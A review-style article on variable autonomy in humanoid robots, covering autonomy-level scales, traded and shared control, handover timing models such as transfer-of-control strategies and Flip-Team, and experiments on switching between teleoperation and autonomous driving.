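# Variable autonomy in humanoid robots: switching levels of autonomy during operation as a safety strategy

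## What variable autonomy means in a humanoid robot

A humanoid robot has roughly the shape of a person, with two arms, a torso, a head that carries cameras and, in most designs, two legs. A robot with variable autonomy changes, while working, how much of a job it does alone and how much a person does for it. It may walk down a hallway with nobody steering, and a minute later someone in another room may be moving its hands. Roboticists have been interested in the idea since the 1970s, first for undersea vehicles, then for space missions and search and rescue, and it is now part of proposals for keeping humanoids safe around people.

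Suppose a humanoid robot is carrying a tray of medicines along a hospital corridor. An operator, the person who supervises the robot or controls it remotely, watches through its cameras from another building. The robot comes to a spill, and beyond it a crowd of visitors blocks most of the corridor. While the operator is working out a route past them, the network link drops, leaving the robot holding the tray among people without an operator. The wet floor, the crowd and the lost connection each require a different split of work between robot and operator, and most of the field's vocabulary describes such splits.

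### Autonomy and its levels

Robotics researchers use "autonomy" more narrowly than philosophers do. Beer, Fisk and Rogers, whose framework many later papers adopt, break any task into sensing the surroundings, planning what to do, and acting on the plan. A robot's autonomy is the extent to which it can do these three things in pursuit of a goal without outside control. The goal itself may come from a person, so the corridor robot doesn't become less autonomous when a nurse tells it where to take the tray.

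A robot can also be more autonomous in some parts of a task than in others. It may detect the spill reliably and be able to walk either round it or through it, but have no rule for choosing between the two, so the operator has to pick. Beer, Fisk and Rogers describe a similar level, which they call "batch processing". The person and the robot both watch the surroundings, the person sets the goal and makes the plan, and the robot carries it out.

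The level of autonomy is how much of the sensing, planning and acting the robot does without a person. The best-known scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) and has ten steps. At step 1 the person does everything. At steps 2 to 4 the computer offers options, first the full set, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At steps 7 to 9 the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterward at step 7, only on request at step 8, and only if its program determines that it should at step 9. At step 10 the computer acts and ignores the person.

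Steps 5 and 6 differ in what the robot does when the operator doesn't respond. At step 5, the robot in the corridor shows the operator a path round the spill and waits for a click before moving. At step 6, it shows the same path and sets off after, say, five seconds unless the operator objects, even if the operator has stepped away.

Later scales refined this one or adapted it to particular machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Huang and colleagues, working on military robots, calculated a level from the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the amount of human interaction. Car makers use the six levels of the SAE J3016 standard, from 0 (the driver does everything) to 5 (the car drives itself under any conditions). These frameworks are mostly based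 on the assumption that designers fix the level before the machine goes into use, whereas with variable autonomy the level can change during operation.

### One idea with six names

*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) examines what researchers mean by variable autonomy. The review narrowed 732 papers to 42, published between 2010 and 2021. Thirty of the 42 explicitly defined the idea, using six different names for it. Drawing on those definitions, the review defines variable autonomy as a strategy for interaction between people and robots in which the level of autonomy "varies during operation in response to changes in context".

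Switching "during operation" means that the robot changes its level of autonomy while it is working, which excludes a robot that an engineer reconfigures overnight. Designers can still assign a level to each stretch of a task in advance, provided the robot switches as it passes from one stretch to the next. For example, a hospital could decide beforehand that its robot walks alone in service corridors and under supervision near wards.

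The definition does not require a change of level to make anyone safer. Reinmund and colleagues found that researchers name safety among their reasons, along with effectiveness and efficiency, but that the values behind the work are mostly about performance. Studies that measured safety typically counted collisions during the task. The sample is weighted heavily toward wheeled robots, self-driving cars and drones, so the definition applies to humanoids more readily than the results do.

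Researchers use several names for variable autonomy inconsistently, so the label on a paper is poor evidence of what its robot does. Some authors say "adjustable autonomy" (or "adaptable") when the operator changes the level and "adaptive autonomy" when the robot's software does. Others use "adjustable autonomy" for both, as the chairs of a 1999 symposium on the subject did. "Sliding autonomy" is the least settled term. Roehr and Shi treat it as a synonym for both adaptive and adjustable autonomy, whereas *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2025), which covers robots that both move about and handle objects, including humanoids, reserves it for changes that the machine starts. Some authors also use "dynamic autonomy". "Variable autonomy" is the broadest of these names and leaves open who makes the change.

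### Trading control and sharing it

Sheridan and Verplank's distinction between traded and shared control has held up better than their scale. Under traded control, the person and the computer take turns being in control, while under shared control both are active at once.

The simplest form of traded control has two settings, full independence and teleoperation, in which a person directly controls the robot's movements remotely. Many systems add intermediate settings. It is not known whether the extra settings help, as Reinmund and colleagues found no study in their sample that compared the two designs. Any transfer of control between the robot and a person is a handover, and a handover to the person is a takeover.

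When an operator takes over, their controls and the robot's arm are rarely in the same position, a problem engineers had already met in the 1970s. The system has to remove the mismatch before the operator moves anything. Suppose the hospital's operator wears a motion-capture suit and is sitting with both arms hanging down. If the system copied that posture straight to the robot, the robot would drop the medicines.

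Shared control needs a rule for combining two sets of commands. Darvish, Penco and colleagues (2023), in *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots*, give a common one:

u* = (1 − α)u + αr

Here u is the operator's command, r is the motion that the robot's software proposes, and u* is what the robot does. The weight α usually stands for the software's confidence that it has guessed the operator's goal, and a simple choice is

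α = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the guessed goal and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. Say the operator is guiding the tray toward a bedside table and D is 40 centimetres. At 40 centimetres or more, α is zero and the operator has the whole command. At 10 centimetres, α is 0.75, and three quarters of the command comes from the software. The weakness is visible in the formula. If the operator is really reaching past the table toward the patient's hand, the pull toward the wrong goal is strongest exactly when the tray is closest to it.

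An operator and a robot can also share control through touch. *A Study of Shared-Control with Force Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* (2022) compared four versions of force feedback meant to help an operator avoid obstacles while steering a simulated wheeled humanoid by shifting their body weight. Darvish and colleagues describe another variant, from work on vehicles, in which the operator has full control in benign conditions and onboard software modifies or overrides commands when conditions become hazardous. They suggest doing the same on humanoids to prevent falls.

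Researchers disagree about whether shared control is a form of variable autonomy. Reinmund and colleagues treat it as one level of autonomy among others, and a robot that always shares control has fixed autonomy. The mini-review classes it as one of the two main branches of variable autonomy. The first usage is cleaner, but the boundary is hard to draw in practice. In the tray example, α rises from zero to 0.75 within one reach, which is hard to distinguish from a change of level during operation.

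### Who may start a change

In a human-initiative system, only the operator can change the level of autonomy, even if the robot can request a change. Bush and colleagues built an architecture in which the robot requests a switch based on its predicted chance of reaching the goal, but the operator may refuse.

In a robot-initiative system, the robot's software changes the level of autonomy. The switching program may be a finite state machine (a fixed list of modes with conditions for moving between them) or may be learned from data. Doroodgar and colleagues trained one that assigns each task to the operator or the robot, depending on which it predicts will do the task more efficiently. A program designed to avoid injuries might well assign tasks differently.

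In a mixed-initiative system, either the robot or the operator can start a change in the level of autonomy. Chiou and colleagues argue that each therefore needs some understanding of the other's state and abilities. Designers must also decide in advance whose choice prevails when the two disagree, for example when the operator takes over to edge the robot through the crowd and the software switches back in order to stop.

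An operator cannot change the autonomy level of a robot that no longer receives commands, so a humanoid that depends on a network cannot be purely human-initiative and still respond to losing the connection. Its designers have to give the software authority to change the level in at least that case. The software can start a handover to a person but cannot complete it alone, because someone has to be present, awake and able to take the controls.

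Reinmund and colleagues group the triggers for a change in autonomy by whether they come from the task, the operator, the robot's own condition or the environment. The spill and the crowd are changes in the environment. The lost link is a system fault, which the software can detect far more easily than it can tell a wet floor from a shiny one.

### What is different about a humanoid

When an operator drives a wheeled robot by remote control, pushing the joystick turns the wheels almost directly. On a humanoid, a good deal of software stands between the operator's hand and the motors. Darvish and colleagues describe a chain of programs that most finalists converged on in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government contest for disaster-response robots.

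The first program in the chain turns the operator's input into motions that suit the robot's body. The input may be coarse, such as a destination on a map, or fine, such as the tracked movement of the operator's wrist. A second program, the stabilizer, alters those motions if they could tip the robot over. A third calculates joint angles or torques for the whole body within its physical limits, and the last drives the motors. So the software modifies even a command that feels direct to the operator before it reaches the joints.

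The reason for the stabilizer is partly arithmetic. The standard simplified model treats a walking robot as an upside-down pendulum whose mass stays at a constant height z₀ above the ground. Write x for the horizontal position of the centre of mass, ẋ for its velocity and g for gravity. Balance then turns on the quantity

ξ = x + bẋ, with b = √(z₀/g)

which marks, roughly, the place where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. If x_b is the point where the foot is supporting the robot now, ξ moves at the rate (ξ − x_b)/b. The further ξ has strayed from the support point, the faster it runs away, and the gap grows by a factor of about 2.7 every b seconds.

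For a robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, b is about 0.3 seconds. Darvish and colleagues put human visual reaction time at 250 to 300 milliseconds, so the error has more than doubled by the time an operator begins to respond to a stumble. A further 200 milliseconds of network delay brings the error to four or five times its original size, which is why nobody can reliably balance a robot by watching it on a screen.

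Designers therefore usually leave balance to the robot, and a "teleoperated" humanoid is normally one that keeps itself upright while a person moves its arms or tells it where to walk. In one case, operators in Munich controlled an HRP-2 humanoid in Tsukuba, Japan. The operator usually controls the upper body while a separate balance controller moves the legs. A few laboratories instead couple the operator's whole body to the robot's and push on the operator's torso as the robot comes closer to tipping, so that the operator can feel the loss of balance without having to see it.

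Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova (2013) argue in *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots* that a humanoid has too many joints for a person to command one by one, and they give this as one reason why so few fully teleoperated humanoids existed. The operator also often cannot know the exact angle of each joint or the pressure on each limb, because the robot lacks the sensors. They add that a robot that walks like a person topples if a leg stops in mid-swing, so an emergency stop can make a humanoid fall.

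A humanoid therefore has several levels of autonomy at once, one for each layer of control. The table shows one possible way to assign them in the corridor.

| Situation | Choice of task | Walking | Arms and hands | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | Operator sets the delivery | Robot | Robot holds the tray level | Robot |
| Spill | Operator picks the way round | Robot places its feet | Robot | Robot |
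| Crowd | Operator | Shared: operator steers, robot slows near people | Robot | Robot |
| Link lost | Robot, limited to stopping and waiting | Robot | Robot | Robot |

The balance column never changes, and that is typical. "Switching to teleoperation" on such a machine means changing one or two columns.

The layers are not fully independent. If the operator swings the robot's arm out while it holds the tray, the weight shifts and the balance software has to compensate, so changing the level of autonomy in one layer affects another. Researchers have hardly studied this interaction. Most of the 38 papers in the mini-review varied the autonomy of either the moving base or the arm, and kept the other part still or at a fixed level. The review found no work on varying both.

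### Is the scale any use?

Critics have long objected to the idea of a single scale of autonomy, and the humanoid's layers seem to support them. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) begins by separating two properties that the word "autonomy" conflates. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage by itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They could have done more alone, but a large team of engineers directed them closely because failure was so costly. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They use over-trust for the reverse case, in which a machine has more freedom than competence.

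They also deny that levels form a consistent order. One hospital robot might pick its own route but ask before opening any door, while another follows a line the operator drew but opens doors without asking. Neither is clearly more autonomous than the other. A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2012 and recommended that the department stop debating how to define levels. It argued that a mission consists of many functions, often simultaneous, and that each can have its own division of labour between person and computer.

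Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He puts human control and automation on separate axes instead of at opposite ends of one line, and argues that designers should usually aim for a high level of both. His example is a surgical robot whose automation gives the surgeon finer control. He makes an exception for airbags, pacemakers and other devices that must act before a person could intervene.

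On Shneiderman's plane, a humanoid's balance controller belongs with airbags, which are highly automated and leave people little control. Choosing a route past the crowd probably belongs where automation and human control are both high. A single point on the plane therefore describes the whole robot no better than a single step on the old scale did, so his framework also has to be applied one function at a time.

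In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 papers and found that 238 used "autonomous" only as a label. Of the 235 that stated or implied a definition, 178 still used the term to mean how little a human operator is involved. Kim and colleagues propose treating human and robot involvement as independent quantities. A drone swarm can involve a high degree of both, while a teleoperated robot keeps its operator busy and does little toward a goal by itself.

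These critics are right about whole robots, but the trade-off is real for a single command. In the blending formula, the weights 1 − α and α add up to one, so the operator loses whatever share the software gains. The ten steps also remain a good way to describe one decision at one moment, such as whether the robot waits for approval before it walks round the spill, though they may never have been good for anything else. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

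The criticism applies to switching as well as to scales. If an operator can have high control over the route while the robot fully controls its balance, a good design might need fewer handovers than the traded-control literature suggests. Bradshaw and colleagues add that moving a task from person to machine never simply removes it from the person's work. An operator who hands over walking then has to monitor and anticipate the robot's movements, a different task that is not always easier.

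Of their two properties, a Switch in autonomy level changes self-directedness but not self-sufficiency. It redistributes authority over the robot without adding to what the robot can do. When the link drops in the corridor, the robot's self-directedness immediately rises to its maximum because nobody is left to direct it, but it is no better able to deal with a crowd while holding a tray.

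## The argument for switching levels during a task

Switching only moves authority between the robot and the operator, so it can make people safer only by giving control to whichever would handle the next part of the task better. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) treat the robot as a resource that an operator and a switching program both have the right to control, and say that whichever is more capable at a given moment should control it.

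Roboticists who favour switching argue that the robot is more capable at some points in a task and the operator at others. A robot that always works alone fails in situations its designers did not prepare it for, while one that always depends on an operator fails when the network link is slow or lost, or when the operator has too much to do. These situations are mostly different, so a robot that changes its level of autonomy as conditions change can avoid both kinds of failure. Reinmund and colleagues found much the same reasoning across the papers they reviewed, namely that software reduces the operator's workload and fatigue, and the operator handles surroundings too complex or uncertain for the software.

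Chiou and colleagues use "capable" to mean good at the task, but a safety argument requires control to go to the party less likely to hurt someone.

### How a fixed level fails

The basic problem with a fixed high level of autonomy is that nobody can list in advance everything a robot will meet. Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, a system for supervising teams of exploration robots, write that real deployments "inevitably expose situations that cannot be reliably anticipated". The robot may lack a skill, or it may have the skill but not the judgement. Chiou and colleagues give the example of deciding from incomplete information whether a disaster victim is alive. In either case, the robot may carry on as though the situation were familiar, and if its level is fixed, nobody can take over.

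A robot fixed at a low level of autonomy can fail because of its communication link or its operator. Oberacker and colleagues point out that teleoperation needs a nearly continuous connection with little delay. Delay means the operator's commands are based on where the robot was a moment ago, and a lost connection leaves the robot with no source of decisions. Even with a good link, operators tire. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* attributes errors in manual operation to the concentration it demands, and adds that unexpected delays and dropped connections increase the strain. Operators often have other duties too, such as briefing the rest of a rescue team.

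An alert operator with a good connection to the robot can still give a bad command because of a poor view. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes such a case, in which an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls a Unitree G1 humanoid as it works one of two neighbouring wall switches. The robot stands in a slightly different place on each visit, so the position of the neighbouring switch relative to its arm also varies. The researchers put a filter between the operator and the robot that continuously corrects unsafe commands. Once the filter has stopped the hand moving toward the wrong switch, the operator cannot restart the motion just by holding the same command.

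A software filter like this, which removes only the dangerous part of each command, is also an alternative to switching. The operator stays in charge throughout, so there is no handover to go wrong. The more weaknesses of a fixed autonomy level designers can correct with filters, the fewer remain for switching to address. But a filter cannot help once the operator's commands stop arriving.

Fixing the level somewhere in the middle doesn't solve the problem either. A robot that always blends its own commands with the operator's needs constant input from the operator, so it fails when the communication link fails, as teleoperation does. It also fails when the software guesses the wrong goal.

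### What the argument assumes

The premise that the two levels fail in different situations is only partly true. A hospital basement may have both bad reception and clutter the robot has never seen, in which case neither the operator nor the robot is a good choice and switching doesn't help. Even where the premise holds, switching works only if four other conditions are met.

The robot's software or the operator has to notice in time that a change of level is needed, and neither is a perfect judge. Chiou and colleagues report that operators in their earlier experiments changed level partly because of the context and partly because performance was getting worse, but also because they tended to return to a favourite level, a habit unrelated to danger.

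The party receiving control must be more competent at that moment, not just in general. An operator who has just looked up from another screen doesn't know where people are standing, even if they would after ten minutes of steering. Reinmund and colleagues cite the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who argues that as automation becomes more reliable, its overseers become less likely to know what is going on and be able to take over.

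The receiver also has to be available. Variable autonomy is economically appealing because one person can look after several robots, but that person is then more likely to be busy when one of them needs help. In the MOSAIC field test, one operator supervised five robots. Oberacker and colleagues reported an operator workload of 78.2%, even though the robots' autonomy ratio was 86%.

Finally, the handover itself must be safe. It can cause harm even when both parties are competent, because each may briefly leave control to the other, or both may issue commands at once. Chiou and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in a test on a physical robot, when the operator and the switching program competed for control.

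### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much each assumption matters. Suppose a humanoid makes deliveries in a hospital where conditions are ordinary 95% of the time and hard the other 5%. Operating autonomously, it causes 0.001 harms per hour in ordinary conditions and 0.1 in hard ones. Under teleoperation, the rates are 0.005 in ordinary conditions and 0.02 in hard ones, because the operator is clumsier than the software in an empty corridor but much better in a crowd.

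If the robot always works alone, the average is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595 harms per hour. If the operator is always in control, it is 0.00575. Perfect switching puts whichever of the two does better in control in each condition. A more realistic system detects only 80% of the hard spells and leaves the robot in control for the rest. It may also raise false alarms, which put the operator in control when the robot would have done better.

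| Arrangement | Harms per hour | Hours per harm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot always in control | 0.00595 | 168 |
| Operator always in control | 0.00575 | 174 |
| Perfect switching | 0.00195 | 513 |
| Switching that notices 80% of hard spells | 0.00275 | 364 |
| The same, with false alarms in 10% of ordinary time | 0.00313 | 319 |

So far handovers have been free. Let n be the number of handovers an hour and c the chance that a handover itself causes harm. Let d be the share of hard time in which the operator really does take over, and f the share of ordinary time lost to false alarms. Then

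harms per hour = 0.00595 − 0.004d + 0.0038f + nc

With d at 0.8 and no false alarms, switching saves 0.003 harms an hour compared with teleoperation, the better of the two fixed levels. At three handovers an hour, that saving disappears if one handover in a thousand causes harm. False alarms both reduce the saving and add handovers. If they occupy 10% of ordinary time and double the handovers to six an hour, one harmful handover in about 2,300 is enough to cancel the saving.

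If the operator is free to answer only three alarms in four, d falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the rate rises from 0.00275 to 0.00355, before counting any harm from handovers. That is still well below the rate for either fixed level. If handovers were harmless, switching would beat teleoperation whenever d was above 0.05. With these figures, switching keeps its advantage even with a mediocre detector, but a slightly dangerous handover could remove it.

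The figures favour switching in one respect, because the two fixed levels are almost equally safe overall, for opposite reasons. Suppose better training cut the robot's rate in hard conditions from 0.1 to 0.04 harms an hour. The robot working alone would then cause 0.00295 harms an hour overall, and switching that notices 80% of hard spells would cause 0.00215. With three handovers an hour, that advantage would disappear if about one handover in 3,750 caused harm. As robots get better at hard situations, handovers have to become safer to be worth making.

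### How long to wait for a person

The example treats a handover as a single event. In practice, a robot that asks for help may get no answer, and it then has to decide what to do next. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) developed a theory of this decision in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, after their own software got it badly wrong. The software, used at a research institute in 2000, gave each researcher an office assistant whose jobs included rescheduling meetings when people were running late.

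An early version of the assistant learned when to refer a decision to its user, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. Scerri and colleagues added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake when the time ran out. Another, following a rule it had learned correctly, postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

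Their remedy was to plan the whole sequence in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. They write H for giving the decision to the human and A for letting the software agent make it, so H(5)A means "ask, wait five minutes, then decide alone". A third action, D, buys time by changing what the others expect, for instance by postponing the meeting once. Four things determine how good a strategy is: the quality of each party's decisions, the probability of an answer by a given time, the cost of waiting, and the price and effect of D. For "ask, then take control back at time T", the expected value is

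∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T)[Q_A − W(T)]

Here P(t) is the probability density of the person answering at time t, S(T) is the probability that no answer has come by time T, Q_H and Q_A are the values of a decision by the person and by the agent, and W is the accumulated penalty for waiting. The first term covers the case where the person answers by T, and the second covers the case where no answer has come by then.

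Scerri and colleagues prove that the agent should eventually take control back if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement. If costs rise at a constant rate and the person is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the last, the agent should keep waiting. They also show that no strategy is best in every situation. Buying time, for example, is most useful when the person has a moderate chance of answering, because extra time makes little difference if they are almost certain to answer or almost certain not to.

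Their figures for a small meeting with the user away from the department show how much the choice can matter. Deciding alone scored 14.8 on their scale, while asking first and then taking control back scored 31.4. Asking and waiting forever scored about minus 60 million, because they assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. For a large meeting with the user away, asking first scored 14.6, the same as not asking.

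One of their results raises a concern about using this approach as a safety strategy. As they raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, the agent at first asked its user more often and then less. When the penalty was very high, it acted alone, even though its decisions were poor, because a slow reply would have been too harmful. In an office that means an ill-judged cancellation. A robot following the same logic would rely on its own judgement in the emergencies where that judgement is worst. Scerri and colleagues did let users overrule the calculation by forbidding certain actions in certain situations, and a hospital could use such a rule to stop its robot from entering a crowd unsupervised.

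### Flip-Team

A newer model, Flip-Team, deals with machines in motion. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, August 2026) adapts mathematics from security research, where an attacker and a defender fight for control of a system. In Flip-Team, the person and the robot share the goal of minimizing total cost. An earlier form, *Flip Co-op* (2025), applied the idea to keeping a vehicle on its path.

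At each time step, either the person or the robot controls the machine. A change of control costs h on the person's side, for attention and mental effort, and a on the robot's. Let Δ be how much more the rest of the task will cost if the robot keeps control than if the person has it. While the robot is in control, the person can override it, meaning take over without being asked, and this works with probability p. Alternatively, both can agree to a handover, which always works. Compared with leaving the robot in control, the expected costs are

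override: h − pΔ

agreed handover: h + a − Δ

An override is therefore worth trying once Δ exceeds h/p, and an agreed handover becomes the better choice once Δ exceeds a/(1 − p). An override is the best option between those two values, a range that exists only if p is at least h/(h + a). With the costs in Banik and Hovakimyan's main test, h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, that threshold is 0.6. An operator whose overrides are less reliable than this should take control only by agreement.

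Below the threshold, Banik and Hovakimyan's published rule contains an error because it compares an agreed handover with an override but not with doing nothing. With the same costs and p = 0.3, the rule selects an agreed handover whenever Δ exceeds about 0.29, although the handover costs 0.5. The correct limit below the threshold is h + a.

The two papers also define p differently. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), the companion paper, defines it as the probability that an attempted override succeeds, given delays and the design of the interface. The main paper defines it as the probability that the person chooses to intervene at all, which depends on attention and trust. The equations are the same, but a faulty interface and an inattentive operator require different fixes.

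To estimate p, Banik and Hovakimyan propose counting. Over many runs of a task, they take all the occasions at a given step when the robot was in control and had not asked for help, and calculate the fraction in which the person overrode it. A second version updates the estimate during a run:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × (1 if the person just overrode, otherwise 0)

A λ close to 1 makes the estimate change slowly. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the system should stop relying on the operator and possibly alert them. However, operators rarely override a robot that rarely errs, so a low count of overrides may mean that the operator is asleep, or that they are watching closely and have had no reason to act.

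The main test simulated a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, descending to a target height over 30 steps of a tenth of a second. A second control program stood in for the person, correcting errors faster than the autopilot but at a higher cost. The test used preset values of p (0.3, then 0.7, then 0.4) instead of the estimator. Over 1,000 random starts, Flip-Team had an average cost of 40.5, which is 6% below the 43.2 with the simulated person always in control and 11% below the 45.6 with the autopilot always in control. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which its own results contradict. Flip-Team changed control an average of 1.8 times per three-second descent, which is too often for a real operator.

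The most useful result came from a simpler rule, included for comparison, that gave the person control whenever the drone's error exceeded a fixed limit and took it back when the error fell below that limit. This is the obvious way to build a switching system, but its cost was 55.3, clearly worse than never switching. In the companion paper's simulation of a car keeping to its lane, switching every ten steps also did worse than leaving the simulated person in control, and the optimal policy beat that person by little more than 1%.

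These tests support only the claim that well-timed switching can beat both fixed levels when someone knows the costs and probabilities exactly, and that badly timed switching can do worse than both. They are not evidence about harm, because the costs include only control error, effort and switching, and no real person took part.

### What the models leave out for a walking body

In Flip-Team, one party at a time controls the whole machine, whereas a handover on a humanoid usually transfers control of only some layers. According to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, Chatterjee and Griffin, 2026), an autonomy system for such a robot has to coordinate walking, whole-body motion, perception, contact with objects and supervision by an operator. Alex, one of the robots in the paper, pulls a door open and walks through it. If an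 operator took over its arm halfway, the legs would have to adjust at once to a pull on the handle that their software had not planned.

The models also don't account for bad moments to switch. Flip-Team's general theorem lets the cost of a handover depend on the machine's state, so a designer could in principle make it very high while one foot is in the air. In the version that Banik and Hovakimyan solve and test, the cost grows with the square of the distance from the target state. That suits a drone, which can hover anywhere. But a slightly larger error raises this cost only slightly, while for a walking robot it may be the difference between a stumble and a fall.

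Scerri and colleagues' assistants annoyed some coworkers when they delayed to gain time. A wheeled robot can usually gain time by stopping, but a humanoid in mid-stride must first find somewhere to put its foot, possibly on the wet floor that made it ask for help. According to the *Humanoid Report of Future Standards Development* by IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, most existing standards overlook this problem because they assume a robot that is fixed in place or stable when still.

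Transfer-of-control theory gives another reason to leave balance to the software. If the penalty for waiting grows like e^(ωt) and a person answers at an average rate of ρ times a second, the expected penalty is finite only if ρ is greater than ω. In the pendulum model of a walking robot, ω is 1/b, or about 3.3 per second, so the operator would have to respond in less than 0.3 seconds on average. The real penalty is bounded, because it stops growing when the robot hits the floor.

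If the robot is standing securely, waiting does little harm for the first minute, so an operator has time to look around before choosing a route past a crowd. The hard cases need human judgement but leave only a second or two for it, such as when someone bumps a robot that is holding a door.

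## Controlled experiments on switching between operator and robot

In Banik and Hovakimyan's simulations, a control program took the operator's place. Trials with real operators began earlier, and most used wheeled robots. In the main study, first posted in 2019, Chiou and colleagues built a program that switches a robot between teleoperation and autonomous driving. They tested it with people once on a simulated robot and once on a real one.

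### When only the operator can switch

The program grew out of an experiment that had no switching software. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, collected usable data from 23 people who each drove a simulated Pioneer-3DX, a small wheeled research robot, through a maze and back in three ways. Under teleoperation they steered with a joystick. In the "autonomy" setting they clicked a destination on a map and the robot drove there by itself. In the human-initiative setting they could switch between the two at any time by pressing a button.

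The experimenters deliberately impaired each level of autonomy at a different time. In one part of the maze, they added random noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made the robot worse at judging its position and avoiding obstacles. In another, they gave the operator ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and asked whether the shapes on each card were identical. The argument for switching depends on operator and robot struggling in different situations, and the experiment's design guaranteed that they did.

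When people could switch modes with a button, they finished in 413.6 seconds on average, compared with 429.6 with only the joystick and 483.9 when they could only click destinations for the robot to drive to. Collisions averaged 0.57 per run with the button (13 in total), 0.61 with clicking (14) and 2.43 with the joystick (56). This was the clearest reduction in collisions among the trials described here, but only relative to teleoperation. Switching was faster than letting the robot drive, with about as many collisions.

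Recordings of the runs showed that most of the joystick collisions happened during the card task, to people who kept driving while they answered. The experimenters had told everyone to prioritize the card task. If these people had stopped the robot to answer, they would probably have avoided those collisions without changing the level of autonomy.

### A program that compares speeds

An operator who is busy with something else may not think to press the button, so Chiou and colleagues wanted software that could start the change. Their program compares the robot with an idealised version of itself. A route planner receives a map of the walls, without any unexpected obstacles, and continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving along the best path to its destination. The error is the planner's speed minus the robot's actual speed:

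e = s_E − s_R

Because a robot often slows down for a moment without anything being wrong, the program smooths the error over time:

E(t) = 0.06 e(t) + 0.94 E(t−1)

In the first version, the program switched to the other level whenever E exceeded 0.07 metres per second, whoever was in control.

Suppose the robot is stuck. Its top speed is 0.4 metres per second, but it can only accelerate so quickly, so the planner never asks for more than 0.1 above the current speed. The error is therefore a constant 0.1. If E starts at zero, then after n updates

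E = 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ)

This is 0.069 after 19 updates and 0.071 after 20, so the program switches at the twentieth. A constant error of 0.08 would take 34 updates, and one of 0.07 or less would never cause a switch.

Chiou and colleagues chose the two constants by replaying the earlier operators' human-initiative runs through the program with many combinations of values. They kept the pair whose switches best matched the moments when people had pressed the button, with a penalty for every switch more than five seconds from a real one. This method fits the program to when operators tend to switch, which is not always when a switch is useful. Operators also switch from habit, and the program may reproduce some of those switches.

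In the preprint, Chiou and colleagues report that this version switched so often in a small pilot test that it was intrusive and impractical. They attribute this to its sensitivity to drops in performance. The program also had no information about why a robot was slow. An operator backing out of a corner produces as large an error as one who has abandoned the robot, and the program took control from both. If the robot then made no better progress, the same rule would soon return control to the operator. A fixed threshold also did poorly in Banik and Hovakimyan's drone simulation, where it performed worse than never switching.

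Chiou and colleagues replaced the threshold with fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to one category and partly to the next. The new program sorts the smoothed error into small, medium and large, and follows three rules:

- If the error is small or medium, do not switch.
- If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, switch.
- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, do not switch.

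A smoothed error of 0.075, for example, counts as one-third medium and one-half large, so the second rule outweighs the first. Under the published definitions, this starts at an error of about 0.074. A stuck robot would therefore trigger the new program after 22 updates instead of 20, a very small difference. The exception for reversing probably mattered more, along with a pause of a couple of seconds after each switch during which the program could not start another.

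Neither version measures danger. If an operator slows down to pass a bystander carefully, the planner's target speed stays above the robot's actual speed, and the error grows just as it does when the robot is stuck. The program would then switch to autonomous driving while the robot is still passing the bystander.

### The first experiment

Sixteen of the original participants came back seven months later and drove the robot through the same simulated maze twice more. In one run both the participant and the program could switch the level of autonomy (mixed-initiative), and in the other only the program could (robot-initiative). Whenever the program switched, it sounded an aircraft engine-failure alarm, announced the new level in a synthetic voice and showed a notice on the screen. Chiou and colleagues compared these runs with the participants' earlier human-initiative runs. They measured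 workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which a higher score means a harder task.

| First experiment (simulated robot, 16 people) | Time (seconds) | Workload | Collisions per run | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-initiative | 418.5 | 43.6 | 0.63 | 10.4 |
| Mixed-initiative | 374.2 | 33.2 | 0.38 | 13.6, of which 1.3 by the program |
| Robot-initiative | 392.3 | 28.9 | 0.81 | 3.1 |

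Both arrangements with the program were significantly faster than the human-initiative one, and participants found them less demanding. Participants also finished the cards sooner, taking about as long as they did without a robot to drive. One participant said that even a completely neglected robot would at least do something meaningful. That is useful if the aim is to free the operator for other work, though supervisors who look away can also lose track of what the robot is doing.

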